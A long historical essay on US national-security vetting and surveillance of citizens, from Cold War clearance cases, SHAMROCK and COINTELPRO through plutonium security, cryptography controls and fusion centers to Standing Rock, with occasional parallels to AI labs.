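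In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for Greene with one dissent. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that neither the president nor Congress had explicitly authorized the Defense Department to take away people's jobs without letting them confront their accusers. The security program then covered about three million people, and Warren thought elected officials should have to openly authorize this procedure before administrators used it. The Court did not rule on whether the procedure would be constitutional with that authorization.

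Justice Tom Clark dissented, arguing that nobody has a constitutional right to see military secrets and that the government, which gives access for its own benefit, may withdraw it. Justice John Marshall Harlan answered that Greene wasn't claiming such a right, and that the question was what the government had to do before deciding he couldn't be trusted with secrets. Clark's argument has some force where the government owns the secret, as it did here. It would be harder to apply to a company's own technology, which the government didn't create and the employee may have helped invent.

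Eisenhower supplied the missing authorization in 1960 with an order that gave contractors' employees a right to cross-examine witnesses in most cases but made exceptions for some confidential informants. The Supreme Court also limited Greene's victory in *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), which allowed a naval commander to bar Rachel Brawner, a cook for a private company at the Naval Gun Factory, without a hearing. The majority reasoned that she could still cook somewhere else, so a cook had less chance of learning the case against her than an engineer whose whole profession depended on clearances.

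The last of the three cases was about the test itself. In 1950 Congress had passed a law, over Truman's veto, that would eventually make it a crime for Communist Party members to work in any "defense facility." Eugene Robel, a party member and machinist, had worked at a Seattle shipyard for more than ten years, apparently without incident and without hiding his politics. In August 1962 the Secretary of Defense designated the shipyard a defense facility. The next year prosecutors charged Robel with working there, and after his arrest he went back to his job.

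In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the Supreme Court held that the law barring Communist Party members from working at defense facilities violated the First Amendment because it established "guilt by association alone." The law covered members who were inactive, who disagreed with the party's unlawful aims or who had no access to anything sensitive. The government argued that Congress had acted under its power to wage war. Chief Justice Warren replied that national defense includes defending freedoms such as association. He acknowledged that "Spies and saboteurs do exist," and wrote that Congress could pass a narrower law to keep people who would disrupt production out of sensitive jobs. The Court did not say how much screening such a law could allow.

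The Coast Guard still asked applicants about their politics after *Parker*. In 1964 it gave an applicant named Schneider a list of more than 250 organizations and asked whether he had ever belonged to any. When he said he had, it asked about his attitude toward communism and the American form of government. Schneider, who had left the Communist Party years before, refused to answer. In *Schneider v. Smith* (1968), a month after *Robel*, the Court ruled that the port security law covered sabotage and other acts, and did not authorize the Coast Guard to investigate beliefs.

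In each of these cases the government had openly kept someone from work or charged them with a crime, so they could challenge that action in court. None of the rulings prevented an agency from opening a file on someone. When surveillance had not harmed its targets in any way they could see, there was usually nobody to bring a case.

### The telegraph companies and SHAMROCK

In August 1945, Army officers asked the three main American telegraph companies for access to foreign governments' messages. The companies' lawyers advised that this would be illegal in peacetime. The companies agreed anyway, on the understanding that the Attorney General would protect them. Two years later, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal told executives that they would not face prosecution while the current administration was in office, and his successor repeated the assurance in 1949. The arrangement became known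 as Project SHAMROCK. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was created in 1952 and then took over the project.

The Church Committee heard in 1975 that officials had led the companies to believe the government would select only the messages of foreign intelligence targets. But RCA Global and ITT World Communications handed over most of their international traffic and let the NSA select messages from it. The third company, Western Union International, supplied a narrower selection until 1972.

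In the 1960s the companies began storing messages on magnetic tape, which the NSA could search by computer. By the end of SHAMROCK, NSA analysts were reading about 150,000 telegrams a month. The agency also built a watch list of names to look for in international communications. The list included American citizens from the early 1960s until 1973, according to *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* (1976), a Church Committee report. Other agencies supplied many of the names, which came to include opponents of the Vietnam War. Officials justified the searches as a way to find foreign influence on protests. About 1,200 Americans were on the lists between 1967 and 1973, not counting those on a separate list for drug investigations.

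In *SHAMROCK* (1975), its own brief account, the NSA wrote that the companies "did not ask about nor know the use" of the messages but had the agency's assurance that the purpose was legitimate national security. This is probably accurate, and the arrangement was weak because the companies relied on a promise about foreign targets and never checked that it was kept. They had decided at the start to keep no documents, and the government had almost none either, so a new executive in 1968 could not have looked up what the company had agreed to.

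Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK in May 1975, while Congress was investigating the intelligence agencies. No court had ruled on the program. That autumn, Attorney General Edward Levi arrived unexpectedly at a House hearing and asked the members to postpone or cancel it for reasons of national security, but they went ahead.

SHAMROCK is an example of what can happen when a company volunteers data. The government shifted its searches from foreign governments to American protesters, and nobody had to renegotiate. The program did not exist to protect companies or their technology, however, and nobody threatened to withhold any help from the telegraph companies.

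### COINTELPRO and the Church Committee

Besides watching people, the FBI tried to disrupt political groups through COINTELPRO, short for counterintelligence program, a set of secret operations it ran between 1956 and 1971. The first target was the Communist Party. The Bureau added the Socialist Workers Party in 1961, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups in 1964, Black nationalist organizations in 1967, and the New Left, which included many student protesters, in 1968. It carried out more than 2,300 operations. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages and friendships, spread false rumors that members were informants, and contacted employers to get people fired.

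Former FBI officials told the Church Committee they had started the program partly out of frustration with Supreme Court rulings that made it harder to prosecute communists. Court rulings therefore may not end the practices they restrict. The Bureau took methods it had used against foreign agents, who normally cannot sue, and secretly applied them to Americans, who could have sued if they had known.

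In March 1971 antiwar activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed its files to newspapers and members of Congress. The burglary led Hoover to close COINTELPRO the next month, mainly to keep it secret. Four years later the Church Committee, named for Senator Frank Church, began collecting evidence from across the government.

| Agency | Scale of collection on Americans in the committee's findings |
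|---|---|
| FBI | More than 500,000 domestic intelligence files at headquarters |
| CIA | Nearly 250,000 letters opened between 1953 and 1973, and an index of about 1.5 million names |
| Army | Files on about 100,000 people, created from the mid-1960s to 1971 |
| NSA | Copies of millions of telegrams |
| Internal Revenue Service | Intelligence files on more than 11,000 people and groups, created from 1969 to 1973 |

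The numbers overlap and cover different kinds of records, so they can't be added up. Someone's name could be in an index just because they had written a letter to the Soviet Union.

The committee attributed this growth largely to incentives. "Intelligence collection programs naturally generate ever-increasing demands for new data," it wrote. Officials were trying to prevent violence and subversion, a term nobody defined precisely, and almost any information might help to predict them. Agents risked blame for missing a threat if they closed a case too early, but they risked very little by keeping one open for no reason, since the files were secret. Presidents and attorneys general wanted the information and often avoided asking how the agencies got it.

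The FBI began investigating the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organization, to find out whether communists were infiltrating it. Within a year, an informed report described the NAACP as tending to steer clear of communist activities, but the FBI kept investigating for more than 25 years. To look for infiltrators, the FBI had to watch the NAACP itself, and finding none did not prove that none would join later.

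The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, also studied the results of the FBI's domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974. About 1.3 percent led to a prosecution and conviction. In about 2 percent, the FBI learned of an activity, legal or illegal, before it happened. Prevention might not lead to a trial, so the conviction rate understates what the investigations achieved. The low rate of advance knowledge is harder to explain away, because the investigations were meant to provide it.

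### The reforms of the 1970s

In the *Keith* decision of 1972, the Supreme Court required warrants for domestic security wiretaps. The government had argued that intelligence was too complicated for judges to assess and that telling them about a case could cause leaks. Justice Lewis Powell answered that judges already dealt with complicated and sensitive cases, and that officials who could not explain to a judge why they needed a wiretap might not have a good reason. None of the eight justices who took part dissented. Powell left Congress room to write different warrant rules for domestic intelligence than for ordinary crimes, since an agency trying to prevent an attack may not yet know who will carry it out.

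*Keith* covered wiretaps, a small part of the FBI's work. An agent could still recruit an informant in a political group or attend its meetings without a judge's approval. In March 1976 Levi issued guidelines to cover that gap. The FBI could open a domestic security investigation only into activities that involved, or would involve, force or violence and a violation of federal law. Preliminary inquiries had a time limit and could not use the most intrusive methods. A full investigation required "specific and articulable facts," meaning an agent had to be able to say what the person had done to raise suspicion. The Justice Department had to review full investigations every year.

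The FBI had more than 21,000 domestic security investigations open in mid-1973 and only a few hundred by the autumn of 1976. Most of that drop came before the guidelines took effect, when Hoover's death, Watergate and the congressional investigations had put the Bureau under pressure, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the guidelines from that of the scandal. The guidelines did give agents a reason to keep the number down after the scandal faded. But like Attorney General Stone's limits in 1924, they never became law, and another attorney general loosened them in 1983.

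Congress did legislate on foreign intelligence, which *Keith* had left open. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 covered wiretaps of foreign powers and their agents inside the United States. In most cases officials had to show a judge on a secret court probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent. The judge could not make this finding about an American solely on the basis of activities protected by the First Amendment. Officials also had to follow minimization rules.

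After the 1978 law, an official who made a request to a company normally needed a court order, or in limited cases a written certification from the Attorney General, and the company could ask for it. Forrestal's spoken promises to the telegraph companies would not have been enough. The law still left large gaps, because it did not cover physical searches or most collection abroad, and a judge in the secret court heard only from the government. Congress added Section 702, with its looser rules, thirty years later.

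### Whether anti-communism was to blame

Even if all of this is true, it may have little to do with guarding technology. Americans were afraid of communism, and the government might have investigated the same people whether or not they worked near a bomb or a shipyard.

Much of the evidence supports this. In 1947 Truman set up loyalty checks for the whole federal civil service, including clerks who never saw a secret. Arkansas required teachers, who handled no defense secrets, to list every organization they had joined in the past five years, until the Supreme Court struck down the law in 1960. Film studios had no clearance system but still blacklisted left-wing writers. COINTELPRO's targets had little to do with defense plants, and the NAACP case began in 1941 as a search for communists. The FBI even tried to reduce its atomic vetting while its political investigations continued, which suggests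 that vetting was not its main source of political information.

Screening people for communist associations was also a poor way to protect technology. Christopher Boyce was 21 when the defense contractor TRW hired him in 1974. He was the son of a former FBI agent and had no communist past. He received a clearance and then helped sell secrets about American satellites to the Soviet Union until his arrest in 1977. Boyce later told senators that the investigators had not interviewed his friends, who could have told them how disillusioned he was. Interviewing them would have been more useful than checking a list of organizations, though also more intrusive.

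Fear of communism determined whom officials suspected, but the security program gave them the power to act on those suspicions. The government had no general power to make a private company remove an engineer because it disliked his friends. The Navy could end William Greene's career because his work required secrets and his employer had agreed in its contract to exclude anyone the military rejected. The Seattle shipyard is an even clearer example. Robel had been a communist machinist for years, and going to work became a crime for him after an official designated the shipyard a defense facility.

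This makes the atomic vetting and the workplace cases better precedents for AI labs than COINTELPRO. They also suggest that vetting need not lead to political surveillance. Investigations under the Atomic Energy Act continued through the 1970s while the FBI closed thousands of domestic security cases. The law still requires investigators to consider a person's associations, and the harm this does depends on which associations officials fear at the time.

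## The plutonium and cryptography debates, 1974–1999

In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Congress for authority to vet people who handled plutonium, whether or not they knew any secrets. The commission read *Schneider v. Smith*, the 1968 seamen's case, to mean it could not run such checks without explicit permission. Congress agreed, and reused the test of "character, associations, and loyalty" it had written for atomic secrets in 1946.

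The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was preparing for a much larger plutonium industry. Uranium-fueled reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, and American power companies were leaving it in their used fuel, mixed with waste so radioactive that a thief would need a massive lead container to move it. The AEC wanted to let companies recycle the plutonium. One factory would separate it chemically (reprocessing), and another would make it into new fuel. Separated plutonium needs no heavy shielding, and one person can carry enough for a crude bomb.

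### What the critics predicted

Ayres (1975) argued in *Policing Plutonium* that the country could not protect a plutonium industry without giving up some basic liberties. Plants kept accounts of their plutonium, but the Atomic Energy Commission allowed a measurement error of 0.5 percent. A patient employee could steal small amounts within that margin until he had enough for a bomb, so managers would want to know more about their employees.

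At its plutonium plant in Oklahoma, Kerr-McGee gave workers lie detector tests and asked whether they had talked to reporters, belonged to the union, taken part in "anti-nuclear activities" or had an affair with a colleague. It demoted workers who refused the test. Ayres pointed out that when a single theft could destroy a city, even a measure that barely reduces the risk can seem worthwhile. That reasoning has no obvious limit and could justify asking about union membership, even though it is hard to see how membership predicts theft.

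Ayres expected the surveillance to reach outsiders too. A 1974 report by AEC consultants had called intelligence one of the most important defenses against theft, and had described infiltrating suspect groups as the most important part of intelligence. The courts seemed unlikely to object. They allowed almost unlimited use of informants, and judges had turned down none of the 816 wiretap applications they received in 1971 and only five of 860 in 1972.

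The most drastic predictions were about what would follow a theft of plutonium. Well-wrapped plutonium is hard to detect from a distance, so searchers would have to enter buildings. A warrant normally covers one particular place, but in 1967 the Supreme Court had weighed the need for housing inspections against the intrusion and allowed warrants for whole neighborhoods. Ayres thought that the need to find a missing bomb would outweigh almost any intrusion, and that martial law might follow if the searches failed.

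Ayres therefore wanted officials to weigh the harm to civil liberties before they licensed recycling, since judges would be too frightened to resist afterward. He also wanted them to consider physical defenses that might reduce the need for surveillance. Companies could mix the plutonium with highly radioactive material that made it dangerous to steal, or build the reactors and fuel factories on one site so that nobody had to ship it.

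John Barton, a Stanford law professor, studied the same problem in 1975 for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had just taken over the AEC's regulatory work. He worried less about emergencies than Ayres did. In *The Civil Liberties Implications of a Nuclear Emergency*, Barton (1981) recalls concluding that the most serious threat was the general surveillance that might accompany plutonium recycling. Unlike a crisis, such routine surveillance might continue indefinitely.

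In Britain, the physicist Brian Flowers led an official inquiry into nuclear power and the environment. Flowers (1976), in *Concerns About the "Plutonium Economy"*, warned that to prevent attacks, an effective security organization would have to infiltrate dangerous groups and "monitor the activities of nuclear employees and members of the public." Flowers supported nuclear power, and his commission thought abandoning it would be unwise. His warning concerned what might happen over fifty years if plutonium became a major fuel, and he wanted Britain to avoid relying on plutonium unless there was no reasonable alternative.

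The British government replied the following May. Environment Secretary Peter Shore promised to consider security at the design stage of nuclear systems, partly to reduce the need for measures that might threaten civil liberties (Hansard, 1977).

### What happened to the plutonium

The United States never built the industry that Ayres feared. President Ford put a new reprocessing plant on hold in 1976, and President Carter deferred reprocessing indefinitely in April 1977. According to PBS, the basic concern was that separated plutonium could be used in bombs. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* (2008) also gives the spread of nuclear weapons as Carter's reason, and adds that several commercial projects had already run into economic, technical and regulatory trouble. Civil liberties were at most a minor reason for these decisions.

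As a result, American experience does not show whether judges would have approved citywide searches. In 1981, Barton still expected that they would. He preferred an explicit emergency exception to a gradual weakening of warrant rules. He also wanted Congress to bar prosecutors from using evidence of other crimes, such as drugs, that searchers found while looking for plutonium.

Britain is a partial test of these predictions, because it kept separating plutonium until 2022. It armed its nuclear police in 1976 and vetted workers, but it never searched a city for stolen plutonium or declared martial law to find any. This is some evidence against the bleakest predictions, but it isn't conclusive, because nobody stole enough for a bomb and Britain never built the fleet of plutonium-fueled reactors that worried Flowers.

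Security at American power plants grew in a more limited way. In February 1977 the NRC ordered plants to prepare for an attack by several trained terrorists with automatic weapons, at a cost of about $2 million per plant, according to the newspaper report *Tougher security at N-plants*. The guards remained private employees, and the government never created the federal plutonium guard force that many civil libertarians had feared. The NRC required guards to place themselves between an intruder and the target, and allowed them to use deadly force only to defend themselves or someone else.

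Vetting expanded, as Ayres had expected. From 1990 plant operators had to test workers at random for drugs and alcohol. In 1991 the NRC required background checks and psychological assessments for anyone allowed into a plant's protected areas without an escort, and told supervisors to watch for changes in behavior. These rules were intrusive, but they applied to people who could damage a reactor, and a worker who lost access could ask for a review. The rules did not require anything like Kerr-McGee's questions about reporters and the union.

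The country may have to return to Ayres's question. In June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced advanced negotiations with companies to turn surplus government plutonium into reactor fuel. *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* (Kovac, 2026) reports that experts consider the plan risky.

### Surveillance of nuclear critics

Even without plutonium recycling, police and power companies watched people who opposed nuclear power. Peterzell (1981), in *Response*, counted the documented cases since 1973. The categories in this count can overlap, and nobody knows how many cases stayed secret.

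| Activity | Documented cases |
|---|---|
| Photographing critics or recording license plates | 31 |
| Attempting to disrupt or discredit a group | 18 |
| Infiltrating a group or its closed meetings | 14 |
| Keeping files of information that was not public | 14 |
| Secretly monitoring open meetings | 11 |
| Wiretapping, proven or alleged | 4 |
| Burglary | At least 1 |

Ayres had expected federal agencies to lead this surveillance. Peterzell found no national campaign, and private groups accounted for more than 40 percent of the incidents. Local police usually said they were preparing for crowds. The power companies also had crowds to manage, but they had a financial interest in discrediting their critics.

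At the same 1981 symposium, the civil liberties lawyer Frank Donner described Georgia Power's security unit, which had nine investigators and a $750,000 budget by 1977. A former investigator said the unit pursued anyone it considered hostile, including people who objected to higher electricity rates. Objecting to rates does not endanger a reactor, so protection was a pretext in those cases.

In other cases, the need for protection was a bigger reason for seeking surveillance powers. In 1975 the Virginia Electric and Power Company asked the state legislature to let it create a police force that could arrest people anywhere in Virginia and see confidential records. Its security chief said it needed these powers to meet the AEC's security standards, according to Fifth Estate's *Nukes and Civil Liberties* (1977), an article from the anti-nuclear press. The bill failed.

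The Texas state police opened a file on Robert Pomeroy, an airline pilot who led a group opposing a plant near Dallas, after other police units reported that people on the fringe of legitimate protest might be sabotaging power lines. The file included a claim that his group was a front, possibly for the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. When the file became public in 1974, the police apologized to Pomeroy and destroyed it, but they would not say who else they had investigated.

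Bad information made some of this surveillance worse. New Hampshire Governor Meldrim Thomson called a planned 1977 occupation of the Seabrook construction site a cover for terrorism, but it was peaceful. Clamshell Alliance's *Corporate and Government Surveillance of the Clamshell* (2025), an activist's account, traces the state police's "intelligence" to the U.S. Labor Party, a fringe group led by Lyndon LaRouche that had campaigned for nuclear fusion. A police informant later got himself arrested with members of a related group and sat in on their meetings with their lawyers. The group sued the power company for violating its civil liberties and won damages.

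The activist is not a neutral source, but Peterzell describes something similar in California, where a police infiltrator urged protesters to use violence, tried to bring a weapon to a demonstration and gave false information to the defense lawyers. An open investigation could also harm a group. In Pennsylvania, police openly investigated one group in 1979 and found no crime, but three-quarters of its members left.

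A defender of the industry conceded in the symposium's *Discussion* (1981) that Georgia Power "went overboard," but asked whether such abuses were inherent in nuclear power. They probably were not, since police had also infiltrated civil rights and antiwar groups that had nothing to do with reactors. But the fear of nuclear terrorism gave companies a respectable reason to set up intelligence units, and the reforms of the 1970s did little to restrain them. Attorney General Levi's guidelines covered the FBI, not companies, which could legally do most kinds of spying short of wiretapping and burglary. The same gap matters for opponents of data centers today.

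Barton took some comfort from the public reaction to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. People blamed the government for the accident rather than demanding a stronger security state. He expected a very different reaction if foreigners attacked a plant.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Knowledge is harder to control than plutonium, which guards can count and lock up. The government ran into this problem in March 1979, when it sued *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, to stop it from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government argued that this made no difference because, under the Atomic Energy Act, information about weapons design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it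 out. This doctrine is known as "born secret."

Judge Robert Warren barred publication. He reasoned that a higher court could correct the mistake if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but that wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war. Ayres had expected judges to accept this same argument from catastrophe.

The information did not stay secret. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the public library at Los Alamos, where officials had put them by mistake. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine ran the article in November. *Born Secret*, a book about the case, reprints it. Because the case ended early, no appeals court decided whether the government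 can own an idea that a citizen worked out independently.

### Cryptography and voluntary review

The NSA had a similar problem with cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon developed a practical coding system. The NSA had good reason to worry, since foreign governments could use strong public codes to hide messages the agency was used to reading.

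In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that publishing cryptography research or presenting it at international conferences could violate weapons export rules. Meyer didn't mention that he worked for the NSA, though a Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own. Because of the letter, the MIT team stopped mailing out copies of its paper for a time. Hellman presented his students' work himself at a conference that October because Stanford's lawyer thought the students had more to lose from a prosecution.

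The next year the government used a stronger tool, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The act lets officials forbid patent applicants to disclose their inventions, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for a coding device. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received one for a cheap voice scrambler. Both cases reached the press, and the government withdrew the orders within months.

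The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981 a committee of academics and NSA representatives proposed that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, which the researchers could refuse. Davida, a committee member, dissented because he thought the agency had not shown that it needed even voluntary review.

The arrangement worked fairly well for university researchers. Many sent in papers, the NSA seldom objected, and public cryptography grew into a thriving field. The arrangement also gave each side contacts on the other. In January 1987 the Army obtained a secrecy order against Adi Shamir and two colleagues in Israel for a method of proving one's identity, although they had already described it at conferences. The government withdrew the order within days of press inquiries, and Shamir's team credited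 people at the NSA with helping.

Researchers and their employers found it harder to refuse the government when they needed something from it. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a member of the MIT team, that it would not pay for part of his research because the NSA wanted to fund it. Adleman objected publicly, fearing that NSA money would bring secrecy requirements, and the foundation eventually paid. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast encryption by its employee Ralph Merkle. Xerox, which needed the government's permission to export encryption products, agreed. Someone passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online, and nobody prosecuted him.

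A tenured professor could decline the NSA's request and lose very little, while Xerox, though also free to decline, would have had to consider how refusing might affect its next export license. AI labs now offer the government voluntary review, and how freely a lab can decline also depends on what it could lose, because it may need the reviewers' goodwill on other matters.

### Clipper and Bernstein

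By the 1990s ordinary companies wanted encryption, and the FBI feared it would make wiretaps useless. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would scramble telephone calls while letting the government unscramble them. Each chip had its own key, and the government would split a copy between two agencies so that neither could use it alone. During a call, the chip sent a coded field that identified the chip. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could read the field, obtain both halves of the key and listen.

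The Clipper design was a serious attempt to protect people's calls from spies without giving officials unlimited access. But the public had to trust the agencies holding the keys, and outsiders could not freely test the encryption method because it was classified. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found that the chip checked the identifying field with a code only 16 bits long. With just 65,536 possible codes, a computer could try false fields until the chip accepted one. A criminal could therefore use Clipper's encryption and still defeat the wiretap.

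The Clipper chip failed mainly because few people wanted it. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose calls the American government could decrypt, and that government was the main buyer of Clipper phones. Officials tried other plans for storing keys, but none became a general requirement.

Export licensing lasted longer. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. Officials told him he needed a license, as an arms exporter would. He sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment as applied to source code, the form in which programmers write and read software. The rules gave officials wide discretion, with no firm deadline and no prompt review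 by a judge.

The court withdrew that opinion a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case, which meant Bernstein's victory set no binding precedent. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. His lawsuit was not the only pressure on it to do so, since software companies had complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors.

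Secrecy might have achieved little anyway. In 1997 Britain revealed that its codebreakers had invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept it secret. American academics had rediscovered it within a few years. AI labs' training methods are probably more like cryptography than plutonium, in that others could rediscover them even if they were kept secret.

### The FBI in the library

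The FBI, meanwhile, was worried about publicly available research. Under its Library Awareness Program, which began in the 1970s, agents visited scientific and technical libraries in New York and asked staff to watch for Soviet and East European visitors. Librarians said agents asked about readers with foreign names or accents and what those readers borrowed.

The FBI had two reasons for its interest in libraries. Soviet officers collected unclassified papers that might reveal something sensitive when combined, and they used libraries to meet students and librarians they could recruit. In 1986 agents arrested Gennadi Zakharov, a Soviet employee of the United Nations, who had paid a college student to copy technical material, including library articles, and then asked for secrets. So the danger was real, but the FBI caught Zakharov because the student was cooperating with it. A librarian's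 report that a man with an accent had asked for an engineering journal would have been a far weaker lead.

In June 1987 two FBI agents asked a clerk at Columbia University's mathematics and science library about foreign readers. Paula Kaufman, the university's acting head librarian, refused to help and told other librarians about the visit. *The New York Times* reported on the FBI's Library Awareness Program that September, and a House subcommittee held hearings in 1988. Most states already had laws protecting the privacy of library records, and several more passed them after the controversy.

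FBI Director William Sessions defended the program and did not promise to stop visiting libraries. He did agree that agents would concentrate on specialized libraries in the New York area and would not ask librarians to report people merely for having foreign names. Documents released in 1989 showed that the FBI had also searched its files for the names of 266 people connected with the controversy, including librarians who had criticized the program, to find out whether a Soviet campaign was behind the criticism.

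## Infrastructure protection after September 2001

Investigators in the 1970s had faulted the intelligence agencies for collecting too much, but after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the main complaint was that agencies had failed to combine the information they held about the plot. In 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and made it responsible for coordinating the defense of critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power grids and water supplies whose failure would endanger the country. The government now recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, each with a lead federal agency and channels for exchanging warnings with companies. A proposed AI sector would give AI labs similar channels.

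Private companies own most of this infrastructure, and they were reluctant to describe their weak points to officials who might have to publish them. Congress therefore exempted voluntarily submitted security information from public records requests. The exemption was sensible because a list of vulnerable substations would help an attacker, but it also made it harder for outsiders to learn what companies were telling the government.

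### How fusion centers work

States began opening fusion centers, offices where police and federal agencies pool and share intelligence, around 2003. States and cities now run about 80 of them, often with federal grants, and DHS and the FBI send staff. Many first focused on terrorism but soon took on ordinary crime and natural disasters, partly because most states had too little terrorism-related work to occupy a center.

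A report often starts when a police officer, a security guard or a member of the public notices something odd. An analyst compares it with a federal list of behaviors that may precede an attack, such as testing a site's security or photographing it in an unusual way. If the analyst sees a match, the report goes into a shared system that the FBI and other centers can search. DHS officers at the centers pick out information of wider interest and draft reports for the federal intelligence agencies. Analysts also email bulletins about threats and upcoming events to police departments, federal agencies and often corporate security offices, so one guard's suspicion can reach thousands of readers who have no way to check it.

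A federal regulation that grew out of the abuses of the 1970s covers police intelligence databases that receive certain federal funds. Police may keep information about a person in these databases only if they reasonably suspect that the person is involved in crime, and they may not record the person's political or religious views unless those directly relate to the crime. But the Justice Department treats suspicious activity reports as a separate category with a lower threshold, which requires only that the behavior be "reasonably indicative" of planning for terrorism or another crime.

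In 2004 the photographer James Prigoff tried to photograph a gas storage tank in Boston that is famous for its rainbow design, and guards told him to stop. Months later a federal agent came to his home in California to ask about it. Prigoff and four other men sued over the reporting standard. A federal appeals court upheld the standard in 2019, but the case was about whether the Justice Department had followed the right procedure in adopting it, so the court did not decide whether such reports violate the Constitution.

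### The 2012 Senate investigation

In October 2012 a Senate subcommittee published the results of a two-year investigation into what the federal government was getting from fusion centers. Its staff read all 610 raw intelligence reports that DHS officers drafted from the centers' information between April 1, 2009, and April 30, 2010, according to emptywheel's *The Senate Report on Fusion Center Fails to Ask or Answer* (2012).

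DHS reviewers had canceled nearly a third of the drafts for containing nothing useful or raising legal problems. One draft concerned a Muslim group's list of recommended books, some of whose authors were in a terrorism database. A reviewer pointed out that the First Amendment protects writing unless it plans or advocates crime. The review worked in that case, but the department kept canceled drafts for a year or more.

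Of the 386 unclassified reports that DHS published, only 94 had any connection to terrorism, and more than a quarter of those repeated information that was public or that the FBI had already circulated. The investigators could not identify a terrorist threat that the reports had uncovered or an active plot that a fusion center had helped stop. They also could not establish what the centers had cost. DHS estimated its spending since 2003 at between $289 million and $1.4 billion. DHS let the states divide the grant money, as the ACLU's *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark* explains, and the agency that managed the grants had no expertise in civil liberties.

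FCW's *Panel hits DHS on fusion centers* (2012) reports that a DHS spokesman called the findings "out of date, inaccurate and misleading" and said the investigators had refused to review relevant data. Senator Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the full committee, also rejected the main conclusion. The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012) notes that officials credited the centers with helping to uncover several plots, including a 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway.

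The defenders were right that counting reports sent to Washington misses the help an analyst gives a local detective over the telephone. But the subway case is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the FBI learned of the plotter, Najibullah Zazi, from an intercepted email. Analysts at Colorado's fusion center helped afterward, and their help may have been useful.

The Senate staff also said little about the bulletins that the centers write for police, which do not go through the same federal review. In 2009, Missouri's center told police that militia members often supported third-party candidates or the Republican congressman Ron Paul. The state withdrew the report after a public outcry.

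George Loder, a Maine state trooper, alleged that his superiors had punished him for reporting that the state's center kept illegal records, including some on opponents of a planned power line. In 2022 a federal jury awarded him $300,000 for retaliation, though it didn't have to decide whether the records were illegal.

Infrastructure is becoming a larger part of fusion centers' work. The Maryland General Assembly's *Public Safety* act of 2026 creates a Critical Infrastructure Protection Branch inside the state's fusion center. Since 2025, fusion centers have also circulated reports on critics of AI and data centers.

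### Standing Rock

The Dakota Access Pipeline carries oil from North Dakota to Illinois. It passes under the Missouri River just upstream of the Standing Rock Sioux reservation, whose residents feared for their water supply. From April 2016, thousands of people joined camps nearby to oppose its construction. On September 3, private guards' dogs bit several protesters during a confrontation. The pipeline's builder, Energy Transfer Partners, then hired TigerSwan, a security company that had worked in Iraq and Afghanistan and was founded by a retired Army special operations officer.

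The company had crews and equipment to protect, and some opponents damaged property, but TigerSwan did far more than guard the construction sites. A contractor leaked more than 100 internal TigerSwan documents to The Intercept, a news site, which first reported on them in May 2017. TigerSwan had watched the camps from the air, followed activists on social media, sent infiltrators among them and written daily reports on their movements. Its staff described the protests as "an ideologically driven insurgency with a strong religious component." They treated the arrival of Palestinian supporters as a security matter and produced online material to turn the public against the protesters.

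The documents describe close cooperation between TigerSwan and police in at least five states. The company met with officers and collected evidence for prosecutions. Local police exchanged updates about the protests with the FBI, DHS and North Dakota's fusion center. Police who received information from TigerSwan could benefit from surveillance they might not have had the authority or staff to carry out. The limits on police databases did not apply to the company's own files, and the Constitution would restrain TigerSwan only if it was acting for the government.

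Pipeline companies also helped pay for policing the protests against them. Energy Transfer gave North Dakota $15 million toward the roughly $38 million that policing the protests had cost. When Enbridge built another pipeline in Minnesota, the state required it to pay into an account that reimbursed local police. This saved taxpayers money, but it also let police departments recover from a company the cost of watching its opponents. The Sierra Club's *Republicans Want to Make Protesting a Crime* cites a protester in Louisiana who said that state parole and probation officers worked as pipeline guards in their police uniforms, so protesters could not tell who was employing them. The Sierra Club is an environmental group that opposes such pipelines.

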